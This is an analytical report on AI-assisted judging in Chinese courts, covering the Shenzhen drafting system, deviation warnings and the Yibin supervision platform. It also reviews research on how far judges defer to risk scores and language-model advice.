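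If judges worked the same hours, a 50% rise in cases per judge reduced the average time per case by a third. A judge who spends 2,000 hours a year on cases would have about four hours for each at the 2024 rate and two hours and forty minutes at the 2025 rate, going from about two cases per working day to three. If judges worked longer hours or passed more work to their assistants, the time people spent on each case fell by less.

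The starting point is also uncertain. In January 2025, China Daily reported that Shenzhen's judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. From 600, the rise to 744 is only about 24%, and the time per case falls by a fifth. The two averages may count different things, such as cases handled and cases closed, or include different judges. The court closed 773,828 cases in 2025. At 744 per judge, that implies about 1,040 judges, well below the 1,173 China Daily reported.

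Figures from the system's first three months show a similar gap. The courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases than in the same months of 2023, but the monthly average per judge rose 48.5%, from 33 to 49. Both can be true only if the number of judges in the calculation fell by about 12%. Some judges may have left for other work, in which case the remaining ones did close more cases each, or the court may have changed which judges it counted, which would explain part of the rise.

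The software also does not explain the whole increase. Courts across the country closed 8.9% more cases in 2025, according to the draft of the SPC's work report, so part of the growth in Shenzhen probably reflects a general rise in litigation. The white paper attributes the city's improvement partly to changes in trial management, more specialised handling of cases and efforts to motivate staff. The large rise in the first three months is also hard to attribute to the system if many judges were still reluctant to use it. However, the system was already running for half of 2024, so comparing 2024 with 2025 could understate its effect.

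Even a precise estimate of the time saved would not measure the quality of the judgments. If the saving of 55 minutes per document applied once to every case, it would account for about two-thirds of the reduction of an hour and twenty minutes per case. That might be harmless if judges used to spend those minutes on formatting and standard phrases. But if Liu and Li are right, judges might have noticed mistakes during some of that time. The average number of cases closed per judge would rise whether judges stopped retyping the parties' names or signed drafts without reading them. The court hopes that its judges will use the time they save to listen, establish the facts and explain their decisions, but the rise in cases per judge suggests that they used at least some of it to close more cases.

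The SPC has built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform, and 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were testing them by September 2026, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). Liu expects expansion to be expensive. Some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and less need for the system, and their files are not always fully digital. Courts without Shenzhen's backlog, equipment and local technology companies may gain much less.

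### Will judges continue to decide first?

Liu and Li expect the order of decision, draft and revision to stay the same however much AI improves. In June 2026 Liu said that it would not change for at least ten years. He argued that models cannot judge facts, and that judges would remain responsible in any case.

His opinion about facts already looks doubtful when the evidence is documentary. The Shenzhen system extracts facts from the file, compares them with what the parties say at the hearing and flags contradictions. These tasks make up a good part of fact-finding in a case like Lin's, where most of the evidence is a bank record and some messages. The model that Liu's interviewees used in 2024 was also far weaker than current ones, so their experience is weak evidence of what a system could do today.

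Experiments on legal decisions support the same conclusion, though they do not test fact-finding directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent closely, as law students had done, while the judges were more influenced by sympathy. The paper's later version, *Judge AI* (2026), concludes that off-the-shelf models "perform competently" in the experiment. However, the appeal presented the facts as settled, so neither GPT-4o nor the judges had to decide whom to believe.

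Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes another study, which used real appeals on which the judges had disagreed to examine whether a model favours certain arguments or advocates regardless of the merits. Leading models were "significantly influenced" by the quality of the legal arguments, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). If Zhao had the better lawyer, this could hurt Lin. But good advocacy sways human judges too, and the finding concerns a weakness in judgment more than an inability to judge. None of these studies tested a model on choosing between two people's accounts of an unrecorded conversation. That is a reason for caution about the next few years, but it cannot support a ten-year forecast.

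Liu expects judges to hand more and more tasks to AI while remaining answerable for the result, and he thinks this responsibility alone would keep AI in an assisting role. It probably would keep a human signature on every judgment, and a judge who is accountable for life has a strong reason to check a draft before signing it. But responsibility does not require the judge to decide before consulting the model. A judge could read the agent's analysis, adopt its conclusion, enter it as a provisional decision and request the reasons. The judge would still be fully responsible, and the record would show the usual three steps.

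Keeping the judge's view independent would take something more, such as a rule that judges must record their own findings before they see any analysis from the system. Such a rule could build on the Shenzhen system's existing logs, which, according to the white paper, record the system's analysis, the points at which the judge makes a decision and related operations. A researcher with access to those logs could check whether the judge's decision or the system's analysis came first in a large number of cases, instead of relying on what about twenty people remembered.

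## How far do judges defer to a system's recommendation?

A log can show that a judge saw the system's analysis before deciding, but not whether the analysis changed the decision. To measure deference, a researcher has to compare the judge's decision with the one the same judge would have made without the system. A high rate of agreement between judges and software does not provide that comparison.

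### Agreement without deference

Psychologists who study advice often use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge first favours 24 months in prison, a system recommends 36, and the judge imposes 33. The judge has moved nine months of the twelve-month gap, so the weight given to the advice is 9/12, or 0.75. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. Suppose a colleague had settled on 36 months before seeing the same recommendation, and imposes 36. The colleague agrees with the system but has not deferred to it. The formula gives no value in this case because it divides zero by zero.

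The measure needs numbers, so it does not fit a yes-or-no question such as whether Lin borrowed Zhao's money. It also requires recording the judge's initial view, and a judge who has committed to a view may be less willing to change it. Researchers can avoid both problems by showing the recommendation in a random half of cases and comparing the results. This gives the average effect of the advice but does not identify which judges it influenced. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as they appear in a larger share of cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that shows recommendations in half the cases will understate the effect of a system that shows them in every case.

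Judges' decisions can often match a program's recommendations without being influenced by them. Bail decisions in Houston, made without such advice, show how high the match can be. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 cases in which a magistrate could grant a personal bond, which frees the defendant without a cash payment. Magistrates refused it in 82.5% of them, so a program that always recommended refusal would have matched their decisions 82.5% of the time. The researchers also set aside the cases that no good model could explain and fitted a short series of questions, on matters such as age and earlier warrants, to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, these rules reproduced at least 85% of decisions.

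### Why a judge might move

The judge could have moved from 24 months to 33 for several reasons, and the weight of advice would be 0.75 in every case.

One is anchoring, in which a number pulls a later estimate toward it even when the number carries no information. Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, describe an experiment in which a roll of the dice influenced German legal professionals' sentencing decisions as much as relevant figures did. An anchored judge may read the whole file carefully and still choose a figure too close to 36.

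Automation bias is excessive compliance with a system that is wrong. People use the system's output as a shortcut and stop looking for other information, so a judge might never see the evidence that a recommendation is mistaken. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable.

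Moving towards the advice can also be rational. If the system predicts better than the judge does, a sensible judge gives weight to its advice, and less weight after the system makes mistakes. This requires some knowledge of the system's record, which many users lack.

Finally, a judge may follow advice only when it supports what the judge already wanted to do. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, participants followed an algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. An average weight of advice would hide this pattern, since a judge who adopted every harsh recommendation and ignored every lenient one could appear moderately independent.

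Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the advice, though they can rarely do this in field studies of real courts. They can use irrelevant numbers to test for anchoring, and wrong recommendations to see whether people still check the evidence. They can also change the system's accuracy to see whether users adjust their reliance, and compare how users respond to harsh and lenient advice to see whether they use it selectively.

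### Risk scores in American courts

The longest-running field evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges have used risk scores for decades. Most of these tools are simple by current standards. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, which courts use before trial, combines nine facts about a defendant into a risk score. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such tools, mainly from 2010 to 2025, and conclude that they have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions about pretrial release and sentencing.

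The best evidence is a randomised trial of the PSA with a sample of 1,891. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported it in 2023, and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed it further in 2025. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it was the first field trial to randomise whether judges received a risk assessment. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They wrongly predicted reoffending, or failed to predict it, about as often as judges without the assessment, with no statistically significant differences.

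The 70% is a rate of agreement, so we can infer little about deference from it without knowing how often judges in the control group matched a recommendation they had not seen. Equal error rates do not prove that judges ignored the PSA either, because judges who saw it could have detained different people and made just as many mistakes. The trial does make a large gain or loss in accuracy unlikely. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA's recommendations alone produced more errors than the judges alone, in particular more false alarms about reoffending, so judges who overrode it may often have been right.

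The influence of a score can also fade. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky examined a 2011 law that made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the release rate rose only slightly, and they gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later found a similar decline in Virginia, where courts use risk scores in sentencing. Judges there often overrode the recommendations, and when they did so for Black offenders, they tended to give longer sentences than recommended. The scores' influence shrank over time in both states, which suggests that familiarity did not make judges complacent.

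Other evidence from Virginia suggests a bigger effect. Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Judges who used the scores imposed markedly less jail time, although they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The two accounts can be compatible. The software recommended alternatives such as probation for offenders it rated as low risk, and a large effect on that group might look small when averaged across all sentences. Judges may also have consulted the scores more when they already favoured probation.

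Whether an effect counts as "modest" also depends partly on how it is described. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration with risk assessment were 0.63 times the odds without it, and they call this a small reduction. If courts had been jailing half of all defendants, that reduction would lower the share to about 39%, which is not trivial. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to discount the result.

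Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence in these studies that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and they think this should calm fears of automation bias. Frequent overrides do show that judges don't follow the tools blindly, but not which recommendations they rejected. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations could be correcting the system's mistakes or rejecting its best advice.

Practice can also be quite different outside the United States. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and officials do not see that figure when using it. Much of their agreement may come from easy low-risk cases, but they cannot give the high-risk ratings the right weight without knowing how often those ratings are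 wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

Agudo and colleagues based two experiments on the Catalan procedure, in which the official sees the system's assessment first, then confirms or changes it. The participants were lay people, not judges. In the first experiment, 150 Spaniards read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw its rating before making their own judgment, and half judged first.

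When the system was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its rating were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. In the two cases where the system was right, 63.2% of those who saw the rating first judged both accurately, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. Seeing the rating first therefore improved accuracy when the system was right and reduced it by a similar amount when the system was wrong, so the rating's overall value depended on how often it was correct.

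Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the system's wrong rating, but only 58 chose the accurate one. The other 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Some of them might have chosen it without any advice, since a third of those who judged before seeing the recommendation were also inaccurate. The result still shows why a high override rate can wrongly suggest that human review worked well, because a person can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it.

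Judging first also gave less protection than the 66.2% suggests. After these participants saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43.2% were accurate, compared with 34.2% in the group that saw the rating first, and the difference was not statistically significant. An independent first judgment is therefore a useful record of what the person thought, but people may abandon it when the system disagrees.

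In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Agudo and colleagues had removed the ambiguous witness statements to make the right verdict obvious. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the system wrongly indicated guilt, the average rating was 18 among participants who had not yet seen the system's rating and 28 among those who had. Both groups still leaned towards innocence, so an error of this size might not have changed a verdict in such clear cases, but it could in a close one.

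An experiment with a language model gave more encouraging results. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. Even when a defendant does not respond, the creditor must meet legal requirements, such as proving the amount of the debt and suing within four years of the last payment. The AI assistant checked seven requirements, marked each as satisfied or not, and linked every answer to passages in the file.

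After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed real cases, half with the assistant's recommendations and half without. The assistant raised their average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time they spent on each requirement by 25.9%. Accuracy rose most on the date of the last payment, which students had to find by searching through many pages. With the assistant, students also caught about 17 of 18 instances where a creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, compared with about 11 without it.

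The assistant also made mistakes, and students caught most of them, but for several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The numbers were small, and correct advice helped more than wrong advice hurt, but automation bias persisted even with citations that made checking easy.

It is uncertain whether court staff would do as well as the students. Their greater experience could help them spot errors, but they spend only about four minutes on each case, while the students had ten. If staff do not have time to open the citations, the citations will not help them catch errors.

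### What moves Chinese judges?

Neither experiment tested judges, but Chen and Li did in a 2015 survey experiment. It resembles one function of China's court software, which recommends similar cases. They asked 407 judges from 19 courts to consider the case of a woman who had killed her abusive boyfriend after living with him for three months. An official opinion allows a lighter sentence for "long-term" victims of domestic abuse who kill their abusers, but does not define the term. A randomly chosen half of the judges also read that a court in Henan province had been lenient in a similar case, where the couple had lived together for two months.

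Of the 203 judges who read about the Henan case, 161 (79%) said that the leniency provision applied, compared with 145 (71%) of the 204 who did not read about it. Most of the judges who agreed with the Henan court would therefore have done so anyway, and reading about the case raised agreement by about eight percentage points. If it turned no judges against applying the provision, it persuaded a little over a quarter of those who would not otherwise have applied it. That effect is substantial, given that the judges read one sentence about a court whose decisions do not bind them.

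The judges who read about Henan were more willing to say that the law permitted leniency, but Chen and Li found no detectable difference in the length of the sentences that the two groups imposed. A list of similar cases might likewise change the reasons in a judgment more than the result, though one hypothetical case is weak evidence for a general rule.

It is also unclear why the information influenced the judges. The two months in the Henan case may have been an anchor that made three months seem long. Or the judges may have thought that courts should treat like cases alike, which is a legitimate reason to follow another court. Chinese law students responded to the same information about as strongly as the judges did, so professional training or pressure from superiors probably does not explain the effect. The judges answered anonymously, and a court's own system could have more influence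 because court leaders can also see its output.

Real sentencing data suggest that the form of a recommendation affects how judges respond to it. In *Bindingness or Determinacy*, Lin and Li analysed 32,916 Chinese drunk-driving judgments in which prosecutors had recommended a sentence. Under a 2018 change in the law, courts should generally adopt such recommendations when a defendant pleads guilty. Judges accepted nearly all of them both before and after the change, so it explains little. The precision of the recommendation mattered more. An exact sentence affected the judge's decision differently from a range, even after Lin and Li controlled for other factors, and they suggest that the exact figure works as an anchor.

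Prosecutors may also be more precise when a case is routine and everyone already knows the likely sentence. No statistical control can fully rule this out, and Lin and Li think that prosecutors and judges have gradually come to agree on the usual sentences for this offence. Their study concerns advice from prosecutors, who have their own authority over a case, so software might have less influence. But if they are right about precision, a system that displays "38 months" will limit a judge more than one that displays "three to five years", even when both rest on the same uncertain estimate.

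### From a score to a draft

The evidence on risk scores does not transfer easily to software that drafts a judge's reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded software that generates documents from their review and chose risk assessment partly because its outcomes are easier to check. Researchers can look up whether a defendant appeared in court, but not whether a judgment's reasoning was correct. The review's finding of modest effects is therefore no reason to be reassured about language models that draft judgments.

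A judge can set aside a score before writing the decision, but a judge who revises a draft of the whole decision works within its choices, including which facts appear and in what order. The draft also explains its conclusion, which may make the judge more likely to accept it when it is wrong. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations led people to rely more on wrong recommendations. Links to evidence can help people check an answer, but a draft that gives fluent reasons without them is close to a long free-form explanation.

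Another reason to treat drafts separately from risk scores is that a draft may remove some of the thinking judges do in preparing a judgment, which a risk score leaves intact. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One said that thinking through the result is a critical part of writing the difficult section of a judgment. Another uses an assistant's analysis of the cases but then reads the cases personally. These are senior judges describing their own habits, and most judges elsewhere have far less time per case.

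Weight of advice cannot measure the effect when the judge decides before requesting a draft, as judges typically do in Shenzhen. The model drafts reasons for the result the judge has already chosen, so the advice matches the initial view and the formula again divides zero by zero. The possible harm is that the judge fails to change a mistaken view, and Liu and Li obtained only mixed evidence on this from real judges. If the draft arrives before the decision, researchers could run a simpler experiment. They could give every judge the same file, attach a draft in favour of Zhao for half of them and one in favour of Lin for the rest, and compare the verdicts. The difference between the two groups' verdicts would measure how far the draft determined the result.

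Existing experiments with language models mostly measure the speed and quality of legal work rather than deference to the system. Worledge and colleagues describe one in which 59 law students drafted legal documents much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality. In another, with 206 law students, highlighted passages in a legal complaint cut the time spent by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial in which Pakistani judges received an AI assistant. It focused on how they used the assistant, how many cases the courts resolved and how well the judges wrote. None of these results shows how often a judge would sign a draft that reached the wrong conclusion.

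### When should a judge defer?

Deferring to a system can reduce a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge and a system each answer the same yes-or-no question in 100 cases and agree in 80. Deferring can change the judge's answer only in the other 20. If the system is right in 12 of those and the judge in 8, a judge who always deferred would make four fewer mistakes. A judge who could tell which 12 to accept would do better still. The system's accuracy in cases where the two disagree therefore matters more than its overall accuracy.

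Dyevre and Shahvaroughi analyze those disagreements by comparing what the system and the judge have to go on. The system has only the recorded facts. The judge also has information that never reaches the database, such as signs of remorse, but may react to irrelevant matters such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Deferring to the system helps when the judge departs from its recommendation mostly because of irrelevant matters, and does harm when the judge departs from it because of information the system lacks.

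There is good evidence that irrelevant factors affect judges' decisions. In Houston, Manchanda and colleagues found that the same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. A 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In their simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did, apparently because it copied their general policy without their lapses. There is similar evidence from the Los Angeles court, which rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that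 should have prevented judgment.

Language models can also be more consistent than judges. *Judge AI* reported that GPT-4o was unaffected by the sympathetic portrayal that had influenced federal judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers treat that average as a minimal standard of accuracy, since nobody knows the correct sentence. But if most of the judges were too harsh, the models would be consistently too harsh too. Neither experiment gave judges a model's advice, so the results indicate when deference might help but not whether judges would defer.

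Some judges also add useful information. A 2025 study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, examined 62 American judges who could override a bail algorithm. Some did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Requiring every judge to defer would have improved the decisions of the judges who did worse, but it would also have discarded what the better judges knew.

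In Lin's dispute, the software found ten cases by searching for "private lending". Those cases may correctly show that borrowers with her kind of evidence usually lose, and a judge whose only reason to depart from the recommendation is dislike of her would do well to follow it. But if Zhao entrusted her with an investment, the search term was wrong, and the evidence for that is what she told the judge about the restaurant.

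## What happens when a Chinese judge departs from the system's norm?

Suppose the judge believes what Lin said about the restaurant and drafts a judgment in her favour. The borrower lost in nine of the ten cases the software found, so the draft could trigger a deviation warning in a court that uses them. The judge might have to defend the decision to a superior who has never heard Lin speak.

### From past judgments to a warning

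The software finds earlier cases similar to the pending one, estimates a result from them and compares it with the judge's draft. If the gap is large enough, it issues a deviation warning. Li and Tian (2017), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a report on court technology, present the warning as a reminder to the judge to check again. The software can also issue a warning when the list of evidence differs from those in earlier cases.

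In other accounts, the alert also involves the judge's superiors. Fan Chuanming (2024) explains in *被敞视的法官* that a warning of a serious departure makes it easier for court presidents and division heads to supervise the judge. Luo writes in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify deviations to the court's leaders before proceeding, and that some platforms automatically propose "corrections".

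In a hypothetical theft case, sentences in similar cases average 36 months, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 4 months. If the court sets the threshold at two standard deviations, any draft between 28 and 44 months passes, and a draft of 24 triggers a warning. If the court lowers the threshold to one standard deviation, only drafts between 32 and 40 months pass, so a draft of 30 triggers a warning too. Whoever sets the threshold decides how far judges can vary without having to explain themselves. A loan dispute has no sentence length to compare, but software could estimate the lender's chance of winning (90% based on the ten cases in Lin's dispute) and flag a draft that goes against the likely outcome.

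*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* used 460,486 records from China Judgments Online to predict sentences, then flagged cases where the actual sentence was unusually far from the prediction. Misappropriation of funds was among the three offences most prone to such deviations. Legal experts analysed two of the flagged cases to check whether the method had identified them correctly, but two cases are too few to show how often the method is wrong.

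### When the comparison is wrong

If the ten loan cases were the wrong comparison for Lin's dispute, the judge would have to persuade a superior of that, even though nine of the ten appear to support the opposite result. Luo reports that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, finds that court systems have trouble recognising complex, high-profile and novel cases. Judges probably have good reasons to depart from earlier results more often in those cases than in routine ones.

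Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, because most drafts are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts reach an unjustified result, and the software flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 sound drafts. About 70% of its 135 warnings are then false. A superior who knows this will treat a warning as a reason to read the file, but one who assumes warnings are usually right will press judges to change good decisions.

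Courts can reduce false alarms by testing their models. In *论数字法院*, Jia Yu (2024) describes how Shanghai does this. Jia was president of the city's High Court when he wrote the article, so he was an official describing a project he was responsible for. Judges propose a problem for the software to detect. The court then builds a model, tries it on existing cases, tests it inside the case-handling system and refines it after feedback. Jia accepts that warnings help judges only if the models are quite accurate.

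Comparing a judge's decisions with past judgments does not help when the past judgments are wrong. A model trained on overly harsh sentences for unemployed defendants may flag a judge who sentences one of them fairly, but not a judge who repeats the old mistake. Researchers may have found a similar problem in the study of misappropriation. They found an anomaly in how using the money for business affected sentences, and thought it might cause deviations. A fault like that could lie in how courts generally treat such cases, and warnings aimed at unusual judges would miss it.

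Conformity can also make the norm stricter. In the theft example, some judges who would have chosen 25 months might choose 28 to avoid a warning. Their sentences then enter the database, the recorded variation falls, and the software calculates a narrower range for the next judge.

### How the Yibin platform supervises judges

The intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan province, built a platform that automates trial supervision more broadly. Its main triggers are types of case rather than predicted outcomes, so it is related to the deviation warning but is not an example of one. In *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, Papagianneas (2023) uses the platform to argue that automation codifies supervision by turning an informal practice into fixed conditions, permitted measures and records.

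The platform was a response to a conflict that followed the judicial responsibility reform. Judges had gained more authority over their own cases, and many in Yibin resisted supervision because they wanted to try cases independently. Court leaders still had a duty to supervise but worried that others would see this as illegal interference. The court blamed the reform documents for describing the leaders' new duties too abstractly.

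Under rules the court wrote in 2017 and 2018, its leaders could approve procedural steps but could not give oral instructions or change a ruling themselves. If they disagreed with a judge on the substance, they had to send the case to a meeting of professional judges, whose advice does not bind the judge, or to the adjudication committee, whose decision does. They could also replace the judge when necessary, which gave judges a reason to take even non-binding advice seriously.

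The software applies these rules by extracting data from each new case and using a decision tree, a series of branching questions, to check for the four sensitive types that national policy singles out, such as group disputes and cases that may conflict with an earlier decision. Judges, court leaders and staff can also start supervision with one click, and a judge can request it. Some sensitive cases go straight to a higher court. Procedural faults are a separate trigger. If a judge misses a deadline, for example, the platform can freeze the case until the judge reports to a court leader and the leader releases it.

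When the platform flags a case, the leader has to review it and choose from a fixed list of measures. The platform records:

- who is trying the case, and why the software classified it as sensitive
- whether the leader accepted or rejected that classification, and the reasons
- which measures the leader took, and what came of them
- any failure by the leader to respond

If the platform flagged Lin's case as possibly conflicting with an earlier decision, a court leader could ask the judge to report on the case and, if still unconvinced, refer it to the committee. The leader could not tell the judge to find for Zhao. Under the old approval system, the leader could have refused to sign the judgment.

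Papagianneas sees a political purpose in this design. Chinese courts settle most disputes by ordinary legal rules, but the party-state wants to be able to intervene when its interests are at stake. A platform that picks out sensitive cases lets it intervene in them without disturbing the rest, and the records make it harder for individual officials to use the same power for private ends. The SPC wrote in its development plan for 2019 to 2023 of building a "digital iron cage" around the judicial process.

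Papagianneas relies mainly on rules, policy documents and reports that court officials wrote about projects the judiciary had chosen as models. These are good evidence of what the designers wanted, but he did not examine how judges and leaders use the platforms, and he makes no claim about their effect. Courts may not use them as intended. In a similar project in Jiangxi province, some local courts had not used the platform diligently, according to the project's own report.

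### Is tighter control the purpose or a side effect?

Several scholars worry that software will discourage judges from disagreeing with it. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, respond that critics often treat such effects as accidental when they may be the purpose of the reform. In the policy documents they analysed, fairness largely means applying the same rules and procedures in every case. On that view, a judge who departs from the norm is a problem for the system to solve. They credit the legal scholar Zheng as among the few to recognise that smart courts are part of a wider effort to strengthen hierarchical control. Zheng's work is an overview of policy and court systems, so it is better evidence of the reform's direction than of how judges behave.

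Tools that courts build to help judges can also be used to supervise them. *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) compares Yibin's platform with a "judge e-assistant" in Jiangxi, which was meant to relieve overworked judges by organising files, suggesting similar cases and generating documents. It also recorded every procedural decision, and managers could use those records for supervision. Shanghai's "digital court" developed in the opposite order. According to the procurement document for its second phase, the project began in 2023 with alerts about flawed cases, and the court now wants to extend it to tools that assist judges.

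Luo goes further and argues that algorithms are reducing judges' autonomy in routine cases. He quotes a provincial high court that described a move from people watching people to "algorithm-watching-person". He also cites judges at a court in Jiangsu province who said that a drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice". The platform generated judgments from templates and left judges little room to add their own views before the text was final.

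The phrase describes a drafting tool, so it cannot show how judges respond to deviation warnings. Luo bases his account on fieldwork and documents but does not say how many judges he interviewed or how many shared this complaint. His account does show that some judges feel constrained by software. Judges in Shenzhen may have a different experience, since Liu and Li say they can revise a draft freely.

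Older forms of control have also returned. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, Fan describes how the courts have promoted review by court leaders and a system of quality indicators in response to the power the responsibility reform gave judges. He warns that these measures could undermine the reform. A judge who receives a deviation warning therefore has superiors who can already apply pressure in other ways.

### The judge's calculation

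A judge can conform without any direct order to do so. The judge departs from the norm only if

v > w + rL

Here v is the value the judge places on departing, which could reflect a sense of duty or professional pride. The effort of explaining the departure is w, r is the chance of a sanction, and L is the harm the sanction would do to the judge. Suppose that v = 10, w = 4 and L = 50. If r is 0.1, the effort and expected harm add up to 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than v, so the judge departs. If r is 0.2, they add up to 4 + 10 = 14, so the judge conforms, even though their view of the case is the same. With these numbers, the switch comes at a 12% chance of sanction.

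If the burden of explaining a departure rose from 4 to 11, the judge would conform even with no risk of a sanction. That could happen in a busy court, where a judge who closes three cases in a working day, as the figures from Shenzhen imply, may not have an afternoon to spend on a memorandum about Lin.

The sanction need not be a formal punishment either. Fan explains that Chinese courts use performance assessments to decide judges' rank, bonuses and awards, and whether they keep their posts. He concludes that a self-interested judge does best by limiting their own discretion and meeting the formal standard, which saves time and avoids liability. He compares the judge to an inmate in Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. If judges cannot tell whether a superior will look at a case, they may estimate r to be well above its true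 value. This argument is theoretical, and showing how many judges think this way would require evidence from them.

Conforming also carries a risk, because judges remain accountable for the result. If s is the chance of a sanction for conforming, the condition becomes v > w + (r − s)L. With r at 0.2 and s at 0.1, the right-hand side falls back to 9 and the judge departs. The pressure to conform therefore depends on whether courts penalise a judge who follows the norm and reaches a wrong result. Fan quotes a book on Shanghai's courts in which the guides for handling each type of case become the standard for deciding whether a judge has made an error. If courts apply that standard strictly, they will rarely sanction a judge who follows the guide, and s will be close to zero.

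The formula also shows why warnings may deter honest judges rather than corrupt ones. A judge who has taken a bribe to decide for Lin might put v at 30 and depart at either level of risk, while an honest judge with a v of 10 conforms at the higher one. For the warning to work as intended, departing must be less risky for a judge with good reasons than for one with bad reasons. This requires a superior who reads the explanation and judges it on its merits, because if every departure counts against the judge, honest judges will conform first.

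### What warnings can prevent

Warnings are easiest to justify when they catch clear mistakes. Jia gives examples from Shanghai, where software compares cases across the city and can alert a judge that a party has died, or that two courts are about to award compensation for the same loss. Another model found 923 suspected sham lawsuits, in which people used forged car sales to claim the auction proceeds of number plates belonging to defunct companies. A single judge could not easily have seen this pattern. Judges can check the facts in these alerts, so the alerts put little pressure on their legal judgment.

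Alerts about unusual outcomes can also help expose corruption. The Shanghai court found that some representatives obtained suspended sentences for their clients at far above the normal rate. Its system now alerts court leaders when these representatives' names appear in a case, and the leaders must review the case within a set time. A high rate is a good reason to review a representative's cases, but it does not prove bribery, since a skilled lawyer or one who takes mild cases could have a similar record.

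Warnings might also reduce arbitrary differences between judges. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, studied nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, a few departed from it significantly, and fewer still did so for several offences.

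These figures support supervision but suggest a different target. Wu proposes respecting the discretion of judges who sentence close to the collective pattern and concentrating supervision on those who depart from it significantly, especially across several offences. Consistent harshness over hundreds of cases is more likely to indicate a problem than a single lenient sentence, which an unusual defendant may explain. A court could do this by reviewing each judge's record periodically, without interrupting individual drafts. It would still need to check the collective pattern itself.

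Supporters of automated supervision can also point to the problems of the approval system it replaced. Court leaders could secretly influence cases under that system, and Papagianneas links this secrecy to widespread corruption and unlawful interference. Local officials also pressed courts to change decisions. If a leader now has to choose a measure on a platform that records it, the judge has some protection against private pressure, and a higher court can later review what the leader did. Research that Papagianneas cites found that the duty to record interventions made leaders more hesitant to intervene.

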